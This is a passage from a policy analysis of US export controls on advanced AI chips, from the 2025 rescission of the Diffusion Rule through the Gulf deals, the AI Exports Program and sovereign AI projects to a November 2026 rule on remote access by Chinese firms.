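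Their top tier would include the whole European Union, Israel, Switzerland and Iceland. India would stay in the middle tier with a higher cap. Large American cloud companies would still have to keep most of their AI computing power in the United States, but could decide how much to place in any one middle-tier country. The researchers also wanted to tell middle-tier governments that they could move up, without specifying the conditions in advance, so that Washington kept its bargaining power. Chilukuri and Scanlon, by contrast, preferred to publish the conditions, which would give governments more reason to start expensive reforms before they had a deal.

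For small orders, the researchers would have cut the Diffusion Rule's fixed licence-free allowance from about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year per company to around 300. They wanted to stop buyers from using several shell organisations to collect large numbers of chips without review. The allowance would then double each year for three years, to 600, 1,200 and 2,400, to keep pace with more powerful chips.

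The researchers' warning about separate deals also applies to Chilukuri's proposal. The Biden administration spent months helping to broker the agreement between Microsoft and G42, and never reached the wider agreement it wanted with the Emirati government. Four departments (Commerce, Defense, Energy and State) can review an export licence application, and any of them can vote to refuse it or add conditions. If they disagree, the dispute can in theory reach the president. With dozens of countries negotiating and thousands of applications waiting, the researchers feared that Washington might block exports because it could not process the applications.

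With published criteria, officials would not have to invent new conditions for every country, but they would still have to check whether each applicant had met them. Checking divestment would mean inspecting telecoms networks, government data centres and city camera systems. Officials would then have to put together a different package of technology and finance for each partner.

Chilukuri and Scanlon proposed concentrating on a short list of priority countries, chosen for their security and economic importance. They suggested the administration might keep the list private to avoid offending anyone. That would save staff time, but it would undermine the promise of clear criteria, because a country could meet every published condition and still wait years without knowing that it was not a priority.

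## What Washington did next

### Deals in the Gulf

On 13 May 2025, the day BIS formally announced the rescission, Trump landed in Riyadh with a group of Silicon Valley executives. He went on to Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Powers (2026), in *Nvidia in the Gulf*, contrasts Biden's detailed controls with Trump's more transactional approach, which the trip illustrates well.

Trump agreed to sell advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the Emirates and to support huge data-centre campuses there for American companies, according to the Middle East Institute. One campus, in Abu Dhabi, could become the world's largest concentration of AI computing power. In return, the Gulf states promised to invest tens of billions of dollars in AI in the United States.

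The Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, won final approval to import tens of thousands of advanced chips when he visited Washington that November. The Arab Gulf States Institute reported that Humain, the Saudi AI company, announced partnerships with xAI, AMD and Cisco around the time of the visit, and a larger one with Amazon's cloud business. The two governments also planned a jointly owned rare earth refinery in Saudi Arabia.

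As Chilukuri had asked in June, these deals offered far more than chips. However, they did not follow published criteria, and few other countries could have afforded the terms. Kenya, for example, could not have offered Washington anything similar. Saudi Arabia has the world's second-largest proven oil reserves and fourth-largest sovereign wealth fund, according to a case study by researchers from Chilukuri's programme (CNAS, 2025).

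A deal with the president also did not settle when the chips would arrive. The May announcement could eventually bring Humain hundreds of thousands of chips, but Saudi Arabia waited six months for an approval covering tens of thousands, and Washington kept control over the rest.

That control was part of the purpose. Washington expected Saudi Arabia's "sovereign AI" to depend on American hardware and software, giving the US long-term leverage, according to The Week's *Washington’s realpolitik to anchor Saudi Arabia to the US with AI chips* (2025). Both Gulf countries had earlier hedged by using Chinese technology, and they have good reason to keep hedging if they know Washington wants leverage over them.

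### The American AI Exports Program

Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025 to help American companies sell "full-stack" packages abroad. Each package combines chips, servers and cloud services with data systems, AI models, security measures and applications for uses such as health care or farming. Groups of companies apply to the Commerce Department and name the countries they want to sell to. Under the order, the packages that Commerce selects are eligible for loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, political risk insurance and feasibility studies.

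This programme is closer to Chilukuri's partnership than any of the administration's other measures. It treats chips as one part of what a country needs, and it addresses his complaint that American buyers' options were scattered across companies and agencies. The main difference is that Chilukuri and Scanlon wanted foreign governments to request a partnership after reading Washington's conditions, whereas the programme starts when American companies choose a market. Companies will tend to choose customers who can pay, so a poor country that Washington considers important may get no offer.

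CNAS raised this problem in December 2025 in its comments to the government, *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad*. CNAS suggested presenting the programme as open to every country while concentrating public money on "swing markets", where private companies were likely to invest less than American interests required. The published summary names no authors, so the recommendations cannot be credited to Chilukuri, though the one on swing markets closely resembles the short list of priority countries that he and Scanlon proposed in October.

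The comments also said that Huawei and Alibaba were marketing "AI in a box", a bundle of Huawei chips, Alibaba cloud services and ready-trained models for customers with little technical expertise, and that Chinese open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) were outperforming American ones in many languages. CNAS therefore wanted a flexible definition of which American companies could take part, and for companies from selected treaty allies to join on a reciprocal basis.

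CNAS's advice on dependence was less consistent. It wanted the programme to "lock in an enduring advantage" for American and allied exporters, but also to encourage common technical standards so that customers would not be locked in to particular vendors. Both are possible if customers can switch from one American supplier to another, but that would do little to reassure a government that worries about depending on the United States rather than on Microsoft or Google.

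CNAS also warned against large sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than the H20. If Chinese companies could buy H200s, China could send more of its own scarce chips abroad to compete with the American packages. Four weeks later, on 13 January 2026, BIS issued a rule permitting such sales. The next day, Trump imposed a 25 per cent import tariff on the chips. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) explained that the tariff was in effect an export fee on chips going to China.

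On 16 March 2026, eight months after the executive order, the Commerce Department invited industry groups to submit full-stack proposals. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) described this as half of a two-track strategy. The other half was a tiered review of chip exports, which the administration was still drafting.

### The draft that did not survive March

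The draft would have brought back worldwide licensing in another form. Foreign customers who wanted large numbers of American chips would have had to commit to building AI infrastructure in the United States, according to the technology site 3DTested. The site objected that these terms would give customers a reason to look for other suppliers, especially if the rules might change again after they had paid.

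A condition like this can be consistent, because every large buyer faces it. Chilukuri and Scanlon had also suggested that partners might have to invest in the United States, but in exchange for finance, research links and quicker approvals. Under the draft, a buyer would have had to invest to get chips that most countries could already import without any such commitment.

The administration withdrew the draft the same month. In Tom's Hardware's *America’s AI chip rules keep changing*, Kevin Wolf, a lawyer who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, said existing shipments and data centres were mostly carrying on as normal. But companies planning a new data centre, he said, could not tell whether Washington would cut off the country a week or a year later. Some held back investment, while others rushed to build before the policy changed. Southeast Asia attracted more than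 $55 billion of investment in 2025 despite the uncertainty.

That figure counts against the view that unstable rules drive customers away quickly. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told Tom's Hardware that a buyer who was denied American AI chips would usually get no AI chips at all, because China had so few to sell. Nvidia had 81 per cent of the market for data-centre chips by revenue. Washington could therefore be unpredictable about chips for a while without losing many customers, but it had no such advantage in AI models, because customers can download a Chinese alternative for free.

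Quartz (2026) reported that BIS issued guidance on 31 May confirming that its 2023 chip licence requirement still applied to Chinese companies abroad, including their subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips from somebody else.

### Governments that want their own AI

Chilukuri returned to the question of dependence in August 2026 with *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View*, a CNAS article he wrote with Pablo Chavez, an adjunct senior fellow there, and Ruby Scanlon. The article reports on an index of government-backed projects meant to make a country more self-reliant in AI. The index grew from one project in January 2023 to 184 projects in 67 countries by the middle of 2026.

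Governments launched 41 of these in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2024. The ten countries that joined the index in those six months were all lower- or middle-income, including Ghana, Nepal, Pakistan and Paraguay. Most governments' efforts were quite limited. Two in five of the countries had only one project, and some projects were not yet running.

Few governments were trying to do without American technology. An earlier edition of the index found Nvidia chips in 52 per cent of infrastructure projects, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Most countries that disclosed how they built a national model had adapted a foreign open-weight one. Three-fifths of those foreign models were American, and Meta's Llama was the most common.

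Chinese models were gaining ground, however. They had barely featured before 2025 but now appeared in projects in six countries, including Egypt, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates, which all used Alibaba's Qwen. The UAE was Washington's partner in one of the largest data-centre projects in the world, yet it still had a national project built on a Chinese model. That is awkward for the theory behind the Gulf deals, because it shows that supplying chips does not determine which models run on them.

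Other governments were training models from scratch because they feared that foreign suppliers might cut them off. Such models made up about 40 per cent of all national model projects. They were far behind the best models. About two-thirds had fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had 2.8 trillion. But a weaker model can be good enough for a particular job. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, which Switzerland had trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model translated them better than one of Meta's Llama models.

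Chavez, Chilukuri and Scanlon concluded that getting other countries to adopt the whole American stack was "neither realistic nor wise", because not even close allies would accept so much dependence. They wanted the United States to become the "sovereign partner of choice", helping governments build what they wanted with American technology in it, and to make access "more predictable, transparent, and reliable". This position is softer than the October proposal, which made divestment from Chinese infrastructure a condition of partnership. Neither the article nor the October proposal explains what would make access predictable.

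The index also complicates Chilukuri's argument that a chip rule covers too little. Infrastructure, such as data centres and schemes that give researchers computing time, made up 80 per cent of the new projects in the first half of 2026. Those projects also need finance and electricity, but none can start without chips. For most governments in the index, the first question is still who may buy chips and on what terms.

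### The November 2026 rule

BIS released its interim final rule in mid-November 2026, days after Jensen Huang briefly resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. The surrounding scandal drew attention to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. Chilukuri and his colleague Emily Kilcrease had just called the affair a "wake-up call for Congress" in the title of an article for CNAS. Chilukuri does not appear to have commented on the rule, so any comparison with his views must rely on his earlier writing.

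McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, describes how Megaspeed got its chips. In late 2023, three weeks after Washington tightened its controls on Chinese companies abroad, a newly created Singapore entity took ownership of the company. Megaspeed ended that year with $5.7 million in cash and no experience of running data centres. It still secured Alibaba as its main customer, borrowed billions of dollars and bought AI chips worth billions. Its suppliers needed no licence because it was, on paper, a Singapore company.

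Renting the chips to a Chinese customer was legal in itself because BIS had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November rule gets round this by regulating the supply of chips to the data centre. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. BIS will consider applications case by case.

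"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster. That is about 760 H100-equivalents. The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by dividing a customer's work among them. The limit is low, because 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations at which the Diffusion Rule restricted remote training. The new control also covers running models, which the Diffusion Rule did not restrict, but it exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

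The duty continues after delivery, so if a data centre later starts serving large Chinese customers, its owner or operator must get a licence. Data centres that already had such customers when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". Everyone else had to comply from 19 November, with a short exception for some shipments already on their way.

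The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customers are. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Older licence requirements for embargoed countries and parts of the Middle East and Central Asia are back in force as well. Most other countries face no general licence requirement and no cap. For an order of 5,000 H100-equivalents, the change from the Diffusion Rule looks like this:

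| Buyer | Under the Diffusion Rule | Under the November rule |
|---|---|---|
| Polish company in Poland | Licence, counted against Poland's cap | No licence |
| Indonesian company in Indonesia | Licence, counted against Indonesia's cap | Licence, no cap |
| American cloud company in Indonesia | No separate licence if it had universal validated status | No licence, but the exporter must report |

All three would need a licence under the November rule if they planned to rent more than about 760 of the chips to Chinese companies.

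The remote-access control has one of the qualities that Chilukuri and Scanlon had praised in the Diffusion Rule. It sets a numerical limit that applies in every country, so a data-centre operator can work out in advance whether a contract will exceed it. Their partnership proposal, by contrast, had no specific remedy for remote access.

The list of five countries is much harder to reconcile with what he wanted. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the risk of diversion there as "higher-than-normal" in one passage and "unacceptable" in another, and a government could not learn from either phrase what it would have to change to get off the list. The Commerce Secretary can add any other country after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Commerce also warned that countries that tolerate evasion might face import restrictions or a lower status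 in the export control system. Chilukuri and Scanlon had objected to this mixture of tariffs and export controls when they wrote about why governments distrusted Washington.

Chilukuri and Scanlon had visited four countries for their study, including two of the five, Indonesia and Brazil. They had wanted Washington to give Indonesia clear steps towards the top tier. Instead, Indonesia moved from a middle tier shared with most of the world to a list of five countries. It no longer has a cap, which may matter more to its companies, but an Indonesian operator now needs permission for chips that an American competitor in the same city can import freely. Indonesia's government, which started a national AI project to reduce its dependence on American cloud companies, will notice this difference in treatment.

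The distinction makes sense because American investigators can reach American companies more easily, and the Megaspeed case shows that a local address can be misleading. But the exemption depends more on the buyer's nationality than on its security. The Diffusion Rule would at least have let an Indonesian operator earn approval by meeting published standards.

The way the rule was issued did little for predictability either. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Commerce used its powers under a 2018 law to skip the usual notice and comment period. Foreign operators therefore had no formal chance to object before the rule took effect. Unusually, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council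 had written the rule, so a foreign ministry that had spent the year talking to Commerce might have been dealing with the wrong department. However, after relying on a press release for eighteen months, exporters now had a regulation that the government intended to enforce.

McGuire called the rule a positive step but pointed out that US controls still do not stop suppliers from selling AI chips to Chinese companies inside the United States. Megaspeed had bought many of its chips from Aivres, the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker, and may have continued to after Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025.

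McGuire expected Congress to pass three export-control measures by the end of 2026. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would write restrictions on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months, so that the administration could not lift them on its own. The Overwatch restrictions concern only China, though a similar law could have fixed the terms on which Indonesia or Brazil may buy American chips.
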